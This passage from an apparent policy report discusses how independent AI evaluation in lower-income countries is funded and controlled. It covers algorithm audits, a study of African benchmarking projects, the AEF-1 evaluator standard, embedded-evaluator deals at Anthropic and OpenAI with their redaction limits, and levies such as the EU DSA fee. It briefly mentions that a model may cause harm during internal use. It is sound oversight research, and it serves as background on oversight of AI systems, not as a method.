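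The total depends heavily on what counts as an audit. The paper describes no systematic search, and it names only six published audits that seem to fit its definition. It excludes the thirteen GIZ assessments and more than a dozen reviews of public systems by GobLab, a Chilean university group, as too light to be audits. Including them all would bring the total above thirty, which is still very few given that researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone. The United Kingdom had 524 firms selling AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services) in 2024.

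### One published audit and two that stayed secret

The hospital audit of Robot Laura is an example of what the money can buy. The system warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient is likely to deteriorate, and it had processed 8.6 million visits by 2021. It classifies a patient's risk from the last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation, over 24 hours. Eticas interviewed developers and clinicians, reviewed how the system handled personal data, and analysed 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital.

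The system predicted far more deaths than occurred: 31.2% against 17.4% for men, and 26.2% against 12.3% for women. It was designed to do so because a false alarm does less harm than a missed emergency. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with only 39.3% of those for women. The system also missed deterioration disproportionately often in women of that age. An overall accuracy figure would not have revealed these differences. Eticas recommended that the hospitals warn their staff, recalibrate the alert threshold and publish error rates by group. One hospital's records are not enough to establish how Robot Laura performed at the other sites.

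In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a system in another Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk, based on 280 variables from sources such as school and criminal records. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, because that was the outcome it could predict best, but officials presented the score as the child's risk of harm. The model largely missed children whose suffering the agency had never learned of. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of its training and test data.

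The system's reported "area under the curve" was 0.94. This means that if you pick at random one child who was separated and one who was not, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. A caseworker who heard "94%" would have expected much better results than the system gave in use. At the threshold local offices used, which flagged the top 5% of children, it caught only 73% of those who were separated. About three children in every 1,000 were separated, so the system would flag 50 of every 1,000 children and catch about two of the three.

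The institution that financed the child-welfare system prompted this audit, which Eticas delivered in March 2020. Nobody published it at the time. An audit of a national job-matching system in 2020 and 2021, which covered more than 25,000 job seekers, also went unpublished. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe that audit's scope but not its results. They have now published the child-welfare findings without naming the country, so its citizens still cannot ask their government whether it fixed the model.

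### Is the shortage one of demand or of skill?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that money and an obligation to buy audits are missing, and that skill will follow once somebody has to buy them. They have an interest in this conclusion, which is a reason to check it against other evidence. The paper discloses that Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, and a rule requiring audits would bring it customers. Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors.

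Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa and reports shortages of specialist skills, time, money and computing power. CIPESA's *Stakeholders Call for Digital Transformation That Bridges Business and Digital Rights* describes an assessment, apparently of Uganda, that also found a shortage of AI skills. Some funders are paying for basic training. Kalemera (2026) describes a grant for Women in Data Science and AI Zambia to teach how to detect algorithmic bias.

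The Eticas paper gives some support to the other side. It says its audits were cheap because the auditors had already done several hundred and knew where to look. A new team in Kampala would not have that advantage. Paying for audits also does not build state capacity, which the paper calls the binding constraint on AI projects, since a landslide warning is useless if no official can get it to the village.

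Still, they are probably right that the shortage persists for lack of demand. Few engineers will train as auditors if no one hires auditors, and the GIZ assessments show that teams in Uganda, Ghana and Kenya will open their code and data to outsiders when a funder arranges it. But the present lack of skill limits how fast the profession could grow. If every lender required an audit next month, firms from rich countries would win most of the contracts. A requirement should therefore begin with the systems that have the most power over people, and each contract should pay for local evaluators to do a growing part of the work.

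### Making evaluation a condition of the money

The remedy needs no new law. Whoever pays for an AI system, whether a development bank, a foundation or a ministry buying software, can refuse to pay unless the project includes an independent evaluation and publishes the result. Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask funders for five commitments:

1. Require independent evaluation from design through to use, in proportion to the system's power over people, and pay for it from the project's own budget.
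2. Measure what happens to people, with the help of local experts and the communities concerned, instead of relying on the model's test scores.
3. Add AI risks to the checks that funders already make on applicants and to the impact studies they already commission.
4. Write publication into the contract before anyone knows the findings.
5. Spend on open tests and tools that work with any company's model.

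They add that people in the regions where the systems operate should build and hold the capacity to evaluate them.

Suppose a bank lends a health ministry $10 million over four years for a system that advises nurses which patients to send to hospital. Before signing, the bank classes the project as high-risk because a wrong answer could kill someone. The loan agreement reserves 3% of the money for evaluation, gives the evaluator access to the software, its records and anonymised patient outcomes, and sets a date for publishing the results. The supplier accepts the same terms in its own contract, since otherwise it could refuse access. The bank or an outside panel picks the evaluator, so that neither the ministry nor the supplier can choose a lenient one.

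The evaluator tests the system before launch, and the bank releases the money for national use only after the report is public and the ministry has fixed the serious faults. The evaluator runs further tests once nurses are using the system. The paper suggests no percentage, so both the 3% and the amounts below are assumptions.

| Use of the set-aside | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audit before launch | $90,000 |
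| Two further rounds after launch | $100,000 |
| Finding out what happened to patients, including those not sent to hospital | $60,000 |
| Publication, translation and meetings with patients | $20,000 |
| Reserve for retesting if the supplier changes the model | $30,000 |
| **Total: 3% of $10 million** | **$300,000** |

If an engineer costs $30,000 a year, the first $90,000 would employ two engineers for a year and leave $30,000 for native speakers, clinicians and model use. An international firm would probably do less work for the same money.

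A flat percentage works poorly for small projects. Three percent of a $200,000 pilot is $6,000, but testing a project in four languages costs about the same whether it is large or small. A lender could combine the set-asides from several pilots and spend the money on the riskiest ones, or require a full audit only when a pilot expands.

A 3% rule applied to all of the estimated $350 million to $600 million a year would raise $10.5 million to $18 million, enough to run one regional institute and perhaps most of a second. The real amount would be lower, because some of that funding pays for training and research that produce no system to audit. The income is fairly predictable while a project lasts and stops when it ends. Evaluators paid this way can plan a few years of work, but they can only test systems in the lender's portfolio.

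### Has this worked elsewhere?

In 2003 a group of banks adopted the Equator Principles, which require borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit the principles with creating a profession of assessors in poorer countries. If they are right, this is good evidence for their claim that skills follow demand. But they cite no study of whether the assessments reduced the damage from these projects, and a borrower that commissions its own assessment has reason to prefer a favorable one.

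Medical journals offer a better-documented case. Companies and researchers could once leave a disappointing trial unpublished or report whichever outcome looked best. In 2005 leading editors began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. They had no legal power over researchers, but they controlled publication in their journals, much as a lender controls access to money. Registrations on the main American database tripled within two years.

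Galdon Clavell and Magaard also report that the share of large, publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% after it. The figures come from a 2015 study by Kaplan and Irvin, which compared only 55 trials and divided them at the year 2000, five years before the editors' rule, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Changes in trial design or standard treatment could also explain part of the fall. Registration clearly made selective reporting harder, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

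Other cases suggest that compliance depends heavily on enforcement. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the law published one. By contrast, over 80% of researchers complied with rules on free public access to their papers once funders tied grant payments to compliance. A lender should therefore withhold a payment until the report is public. The child-welfare audit had a funder, but no clause stopped the institutions it might embarrass from deciding whether to publish it.

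A borrower could still go to a lender that asks for less, or accept free credits from an AI company. This matters less if a few institutions supply most of the money, because a dozen of them could agree on common terms. The funders would also have to persuade governments that the condition is more than another demand from rich countries. Paying local evaluators would help, as would applying the same rule to projects in the funders' own countries.

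### What project money cannot reach

Some AI systems receive no money from donors or lenders. A government that buys such a system with its own money can put the same clauses into its purchasing contract, but these contracts don't cover private banks that use AI to score loan applicants or employers that use it to filter job applications. Funders can impose requirements on these companies only if they finance them.

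The largest gap in funder requirements is the consumer chatbot. India and Brazil supply 16% and 5.8% of ChatGPT's visitors, more than any other country except the United States, according to Dias. When a student in Recife asks ChatGPT about chest pain, she is using it as a health service, but no ministry bought it and no development bank approved it. So there is no project budget to take 3% from, and no contract requires OpenAI to give a Brazilian evaluator more than an ordinary customer gets.

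## How control of money and access limits an evaluator

A Brazilian researcher who tests ChatGPT has only a customer's access. OpenAI can affect what she is able to find out by replacing the model, closing her account or turning down her request for deeper access, though none of this is censorship. Governments and foundations have a similar influence over the evaluators they pay.

### Influence without censorship

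The simplest way to shape an evaluator's results is to choose what it tests, as a foundation does when it pays for tests of biological risk but not of loan-scoring systems.

A supplier can also let its support run out. Companies often give evaluators provider credits (free use of models or cloud computing), usually for a limited time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published terms of the access programmes that African teams had used. None of the programmes renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones disclosed its rules on what recipients may publish. The IrokoBench team, which built a test set in 17 African languages, combined short-term support from five sources.

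How much this matters depends on which tests the evaluator runs. The small unit in the worked example could pay for its own model use if it lost its credits, but if it also ran agent tests, the loss could end the programme.

Paying cash does not secure access either. A provider can retire a model in the middle of a study, as happened to the *TukaBench* team, or close the account of a red-teamer whose prompts look like misuse. Evaluators who worry about this may leave out the test most likely to annoy the provider, and the effect is hard to measure because nobody outside would notice the omission. Adan and colleagues treat this pressure as real, but they describe no African team that softened a finding to keep its credits.

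Delaying publication can do as much harm as vetoing it. If a ministry signs a contract for a product in March, a report on its failures published in June is of little use. The child-welfare audit that Eticas delivered in 2020 stayed unpublished for years.

Finally, a funder can pay for one project at a time. All twelve African projects in the study ran on grants, credits or joint exercises with an end date. A team funded this way may test this year's models well but disband before the next ones come out.

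### Who designs the test and who controls what it runs on

Adan and colleagues organise these problems under four headings: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over an evaluation consists of design authority, which is the power to decide what the evaluation tests and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing, data, money and model access it needs. Within design authority, the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, is separate from the power to add tasks or languages under somebody else's rules.

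Access covers who is eligible, how long access lasts, whether they can renew it, and whether they run the model themselves or analyse answers that others collected. Adequacy covers technical rigour and fit with the place where people will use the system. By their definition, an evaluator is independent if it can choose its targets, run the tests, publish the results and keep going without a supplier's approval.

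The two kinds of authority combine in four ways:

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Others design the test** | "Extractive collaboration": the evaluator supplies data, labour or a few tasks | "Execution without design": the evaluator runs other people's tests |
| **The evaluator designs the test** | "Dependent innovation": the evaluator cannot run or sustain the test alone | "Constrained independence": the main limit is money |

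The distinction helps a funder choose the right remedy. Extra credits would help a team that has designed a good test but cannot afford to run it, though they would do little for a team that only labels answers for a foreign laboratory.

### Twelve African projects

To see how common each arrangement is, Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to answer questions under at least two of the four headings. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed.

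| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | African evaluators' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test (Kenya's part) | External | External | None |
| Joint agent test (Kenya's part) | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google: cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona: fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
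| Uhura: science questions and truthfulness | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench: 64 African languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench: 17 African languages | African | External | Partial |
| Lelapa AI: its own small language model | African | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI: speech recognition | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti: sentiment in tweets | African | African | High |
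| Qhala: critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |

Uhura shows how a team can control an evaluation's design but little else. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, had people translate two English tests into six African languages and ran the translated tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results, but it could see only the models' answers, and either company could have ended its access.

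In the Barcelona study, hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. They trained the model on a single standard graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware cannot explain why the African hospitals only collected images.

The main finding is that African teams with design authority but no infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they partly built this link into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. This understates how much the finding follows from the definitions. Their scale rates a team as "partial" if it controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw, so a team that designs its own test and borrows everything else cannot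 score higher, however freely it works.

The coding is also somewhat debatable. Their rule treats provider credits as partial control of infrastructure, and they applied it to Lelapa, a South African company that used free Microsoft computing. They coded Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as external, although these ran largely on credits too. This may be because all three also depended on OpenAI's programme, while Lelapa owned the model it tested. Either coding would leave all four projects at "partial".

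Adan and colleagues treat grants more leniently than credits. They count a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder cannot take it back at will during the funded period. That is reasonable for judging a single study. But Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation with a "high" rating, depends on the Hewlett Foundation to renew its grant, and a permanent institute could close as easily for lack of a grant as for lack of credits.

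The study does establish that African teams rarely controlled the whole process. Of the eight projects with an African evaluator who helped run or analyse tests, only Sunbird and SAfriSenti rated "high". Neither needed much equipment. Sunbird used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $50 at Hugging Face's listed H100 price, and the SAfriSenti team used university computers, some paid cloud time and volunteer annotators. However, Sunbird tested speech models it had trained itself, and SAfriSenti adapted existing multilingual models. Both projects are good precedents for testing open models, but they don't show how to get independent access to a closed one.

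The pattern comes from twelve projects, chosen partly because they left good public records, so it is not a statistical result. The sample also does not cover lower-income countries outside Africa.

### Ten institutes in three joint exercises

If the pattern came only from poverty, institutes in rich countries should both design and run their own tests. Adan and colleagues checked this against three exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. They coded the role of each of the ten members in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States skipped the third. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the records have no information about the member's role.

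Singapore and the United Kingdom led all three exercises and ran models in each. The United States and Japan each led one exercise and ran models in it. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises but led neither, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran their own tests in one exercise without leading it. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise.

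In February 2025, Kenya's staff judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. By July they were also building ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with tools for them. France was the only other member without a leading role to contribute new tasks. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides, even though the automated graders were among the least reliable in Kiswahili.

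Canada translated material, judged answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Its recorded influence on the design was smaller than Kenya's because it contributed no new tasks in either exercise. Yet Canada set aside about $7 million a year for its institute and could presumably have afforded to run some models, so a country's income does not determine its role.

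The published reports do not show whether either country chose its role. Canada may have volunteered for language work, and Kenya may have preferred to spend its staff time on new tasks. A report may also leave out work a participant did. Roles can also change quickly. France had no recorded model runs in February but ran its own tests in July.

A better test of the arrangement is whether Kenya could run its ten tasks on the next model without asking Singapore. No public record shows that it has the right to do so. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise receive model access directly, lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. A funder could write these terms into a grant at little cost.

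### AEF-1, a minimum standard for one evaluation

Evaluators in rich countries have drawn up a standard of their own. The nonprofit lab Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, which published AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and it includes a checklist. As Adan and colleagues describe it, an evaluator should have:

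- **Access:** at least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings
- **Computing:** enough to explore, revise and repeat the tests
- **Time:** enough for a thorough assessment
- **Freedom of analysis:** control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results
- **Openness:** a clear account of the methods

None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documents all of these conditions, though Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest. This result is less damning than it looks because few academic evaluations anywhere would pass, and AEF-1 is meant for outside tests of companies' systems.

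The standard also covers conflicts of interest, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test but does not expressly bar control by one, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Another objection is that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy, even if the current evaluation meets every condition.

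A stricter disclosure rule could fix most of the employment and ownership problems, but not the problem of future access, because the company would still choose which evaluators return. The remedy would be access that lasts several years, or access that the company must give to anyone who meets a published test.

The forum went somewhat further in September 2026, when companies began promising to place outside evaluators inside their offices. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), called for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with such companies, and that accept no reward tied to their findings. It also asked that evaluators have full editorial control. Even these conditions apply only once a company has let the evaluator in.

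### The terms that evaluators obtained in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late to address some dangers. A model may do harm while staff are using it inside the company, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model.

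In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

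The evaluators and people writing about the deals give the clearest accounts of the conditions. The main source here on METR's terms is Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI arrangements.

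| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| **Company's power over the report** | No veto, but can require redactions in preset categories | May request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | May request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

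All three evaluators may tell readers how redactions affected their work. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell a thin report from a censored one, but it does not restore the missing evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, the public could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

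OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

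In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another safety research group complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal chat, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz fairly concludes that the evaluators are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

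Unlike the African teams, these evaluators have money of their own. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, enough to fund seven years of the regional institute budgeted earlier. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But these evaluators still do not control their access. If Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, METR's work there would probably rate only "partial" on the scale that Adan and colleagues used, though they have not yet applied it to such evaluators.

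The companies also choose which evaluators get access. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. An evaluator in Nairobi would benefit only if accreditation came with a right of access and the evaluator could afford the fees.

### Access for evaluators in lower-income countries

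The organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI named in these announcements all have their headquarters in rich countries. The five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied document no access to unreleased models or to the internal workings of closed ones, so their evidence arrived after the companies had decided to release the models. Private access agreements may exist, but a ministry could not count on getting one.

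A testing unit in Lilongwe can manage without most of what METR has. It can find out whether a health chatbot understands Chichewa without seeing training records, and it can read METR's reports on whether a company's own safeguards work. But it needs a version of the model that stays the same for the length of a study, notice before the company retires that version, permission to red-team without losing its account, and a written right to publish. These are much smaller requests than working inside OpenAI. A government can put them into a purchasing contract, and a foundation can demand them when it accepts a company's credits on behalf of its grantees.

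Deeper access would still help when local testers find a failure they cannot explain from the model's answers alone. For closed models, the most realistic way to get it is probably for local specialists to visit an evaluator that already has such access, with the right to publish their own analysis afterwards.

### Five questions for each way of raising money

Levies, fees, assessed contributions and pooled funds distribute control differently. These questions make it possible to compare them:

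1. **How much does it raise?** The small, national and regional budgets worked out earlier ($250,000, $3 million and $10 million a year) give three marks to aim for.
2. **How predictable is it?** A director should be able to offer an engineer a three-year contract without hoping that a donor will renew. A smaller sum that arrives every year may be worth more than a large one-time grant.
3. **Who chooses the tests?** This includes the systems, languages and harms, and also the scoring. If contributors sit on the board, the rules should say whether they can reject a test of a company or ministry they favour.
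4. **Who may block publication?** Delays and redactions count as well as vetoes. So does a supplier's power to withhold access until the evaluator agrees to stay silent.
5. **What remains when a contributor leaves?** A unit with one donor may close, while a fund with ten equal contributors loses a tenth of its income. The answer also depends on who owns the test sets and machines, and on whether the staff can still reach the models.

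## Levies and fees on AI companies

A levy is a charge on companies, set by a rule and reserved for a purpose. Companies still owe it if an evaluator criticizes them, whereas a donor can decline to renew a grant and a provider can let free credits lapse. But a levy may raise almost nothing in lower-income countries, because AI companies sell so little there.

### The parts of a levy

A government that wants a levy has to decide who pays, what the charge is a percentage of (the base), how high the rate is, who collects the money and who spends it.

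A government could charge the developer of a model or the local company that sells a product built on it. The developer usually has more money, but the tax office can collect from the local company more easily. Charging both would tax the same product twice.

The body that collects a levy or fee should be separate from the evaluator that spends it. A tax office can demand a company's accounts and pursue unpaid bills. If an evaluator did this itself, it would be arguing about money with the companies it tests.

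For a small country, the choice of base matters most:

| Base | What a small country could collect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local sales | Little | Free users bring in nothing, and companies may book sales abroad |
| Worldwide sales | A lot, even at a low rate | No single importing country has a good claim to the whole amount |
| Profit | Nothing when the company makes a loss | Fast-growing AI companies often make losses |
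| Number of users | More than from sales, because free users count | Companies dispute the counts |
| Registered models or products | A fixed sum for each one | A flat fee is hardest on small local firms, and an open-weight model may have nobody to register it |
| Computing power | Almost nothing | Most of it is in the United States and China |

Registration fees resemble the fees that drug regulators charge for reviewing a medicine. A $5,000 fee on each of fifty products would raise $250,000, enough to fund a year of the small testing unit budgeted earlier. The fee would have to rise with company size, because $5,000 is trivial for OpenAI but a tenth of revenue for a start-up with $50,000 in sales.

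### How much a levy raises

For a levy on sales, the calculation is:

money for testing = rate × taxable sales × share actually collected − cost of collection

To fund an institute that costs $5 million a year, a 0.05% levy on AI companies' sales would need $10 billion of taxable sales a year, and a 1% levy would need $500 million. Both figures assume that every company pays in full and that collection costs nothing. If companies pay 80% of what they owe and collection costs $200,000 a year, the 1% levy would need $650 million of sales.

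The table gives the taxable sales required for several budgets, again with full payment and free collection.

| Annual budget | At 0.05% | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small national unit, $250,000 | $500 million | $250 million | $25 million | $8.3 million |
| Full national institute, $3 million | $6 billion | $3 billion | $300 million | $100 million |
| Larger institute, $5 million | $10 billion | $5 billion | $500 million | $167 million |
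| Regional institute, $10 million | $20 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $333 million |

At $20 a month, it takes about 2.1 million chatbot subscriptions to bring in $500 million a year, and about 42 million to bring in $10 billion. Brazil or India could plausibly reach the lower figure if the levy also covered sales to businesses. Malawi could not, and $10 billion is close to the size of its economy. If 5,000 Malawians subscribed, they would spend $1.2 million a year. A 1% levy on that would raise $12,000, and a 0.05% levy would raise $600.

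A levy rate low enough for companies to accept easily therefore raises too little to be useful to most of the countries that need the money, unless the levy covers a much larger base.

### Collecting the money where developers are based

If the United States and China charged their AI companies 0.05% of worldwide sales and gave the money away for AI evaluation, every $100 billion in annual sales would raise $50 million a year. An equal split among the roughly 130 lower-income countries would give each about $385,000, enough for a small evaluation unit. Malawi would receive more than 600 times what it could raise by charging the same rate on sales to its own subscribers.

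Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a levy collected in companies' home countries would miss most of the industry without those two governments. The obstacle is political, because neither government has an obvious reason to tax its own companies to pay for critical tests abroad.

Levies imposed by large importing markets are more realistic than a worldwide levy. The European Union, India and Brazil can each charge companies for access to their own users and could give part of the proceeds to smaller countries. This would raise less money but would not need US consent. The EU already collects such a charge for its own purposes.

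### The EU supervisory fee

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their providers for the supervision. The Commission estimates the next year's cost, divides it equally among the services, and adjusts each share according to the number of users. The European Commission (2023) caps what each provider pays at 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

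The formula starts from a budget, so the amount needed is known before companies are billed. The European Commission levied €54.8 million in fees in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), and every company paid by the deadline. The Commission supervised 24 services at the end of that year, so the average was about €2.3 million per service.

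Individual bills can be much larger. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Under the cap, a company would need at least €22 billion in annual profit to owe that much.

The fee funds a regulator, and testing is a small part of the regulator's work. In 2025 the Commission spent €42.6 million on the tasks the fee covers, about half of it on 138 full-time-equivalent staff. It spent €1 million on its algorithm research centre and €3.5 million on nine contracts for outside technical help. A country that copied the fee would need to reserve a share for testing, because legal work could otherwise use up most of the money.

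Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, for 2023, over how the Commission counted users. The EU's General Court annulled the bills in September 2025. The Commission had relied partly on estimates from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and had attached its counting method to each company's bill (EU General Court, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). The court held that a method so central to the fee belonged in a general regulation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). It found no error in the duty to pay and kept the bills in force while the Commission corrected the procedure, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final.

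Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the judges in these rulings did not decide whether outside estimates of user numbers are a fair basis for a fee. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, so the 12-month period had not begun. By then the Commission faced eleven cases covering three years of fees. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the companies also object to using the whole corporate group's profits in the calculation.

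The money still arrived in 2025. But a ministry in Lusaka probably can't afford years of litigation, as the Commission can. A smaller government should write the counting method into the levy law and require companies to report their own figures, with a penalty for false ones.

### ChatGPT comes under the fee

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, and OpenAI must now assess the function's risks, commission independent audits and open data to researchers (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI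 and the EU*). Every service in this group must also pay an annual supervisory fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

This is the closest thing to an AI levy that took effect in 2026. No government appears to have enacted a levy reserved for independent AI testing.

OpenAI may nevertheless pay little or nothing. Because the cap is a share of profit, a company that made a loss in the previous year has a cap of zero, however many people use its product. Meta and TikTok complained that the fee burdens profitable firms and exempts loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. The complaint is self-interested but sound, and it matters more for AI than for social media because AI developers have spent so heavily on computing. A levy on AI companies should instead be capped at a share of sales.

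### Charges on other industries

Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, the World Health Organization (WHO) collects a fixed total of $28 million a year from companies that benefit from its flu surveillance, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Laboratories in many countries monitor influenza viruses and share samples through a WHO network, and the companies use the network's material to make vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. WHO spends the money on helping countries prepare for a pandemic, responding if one begins, and running the framework. The same sum would pay for almost three of the regional testing institutes budgeted earlier.

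France and several other countries have added a small charge to tickets for flights from their airports. Airlines collect the charge, and the money goes to Unitaid, an organisation that helps poorer countries obtain treatments and tests for diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) puts the total raised since 2006 at over $2.5 billion, or roughly $130 million a year. A few governments started the charge without waiting for the rest, and an airline cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters because the charge depends on where the passenger boards.

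The Cali Fund is an example of a levy that companies can choose whether to pay. Governments agreed on it at a UN biodiversity summit in Colombia in 2024, and it opened in February 2025. Companies that profit from digital genetic data, such as the gene sequence of a plant, are asked to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year.

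One company had paid $1,000 into the Cali Fund by the end of 2025. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) also records $7 in interest and $10 in administrative fees, leaving a balance of $997. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the total paid had reached $7,085 by 20 October 2026, from TierraViva AI and Prozomix in Britain and E-BIOM in Belgium. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

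Companies said they held back partly because they wanted safeguards on how the fund would spend the money. They also feared paying twice, because a government might not accept the fund's certificate as proof that they had already paid for using genetic material. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation said that the fund overlapped with existing law and was based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data. In *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, Sherrington and Healy (2026) found from lobbying documents that the federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

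Some of these complaints may be fair, but a company would have little reason to pay even if the fund resolved them all. A policy adviser at an environmental group told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no country had a law encouraging contributions or was debating one. A company that pays therefore has higher costs than a competitor that does not.

Governments discussed changes to the fund at the next summit, in Armenia in October 2026. The president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (Convention on Biological Diversity), keeps the rates but calls them "indicative". It also proposes a working group and temporary certificates for contributors. Until governments agree on a permanent sharing formula, the fund could spend money only if contributions reached $150 million. At the pace of the fund's first 20 months, reaching that total would take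 about 35,000 years.

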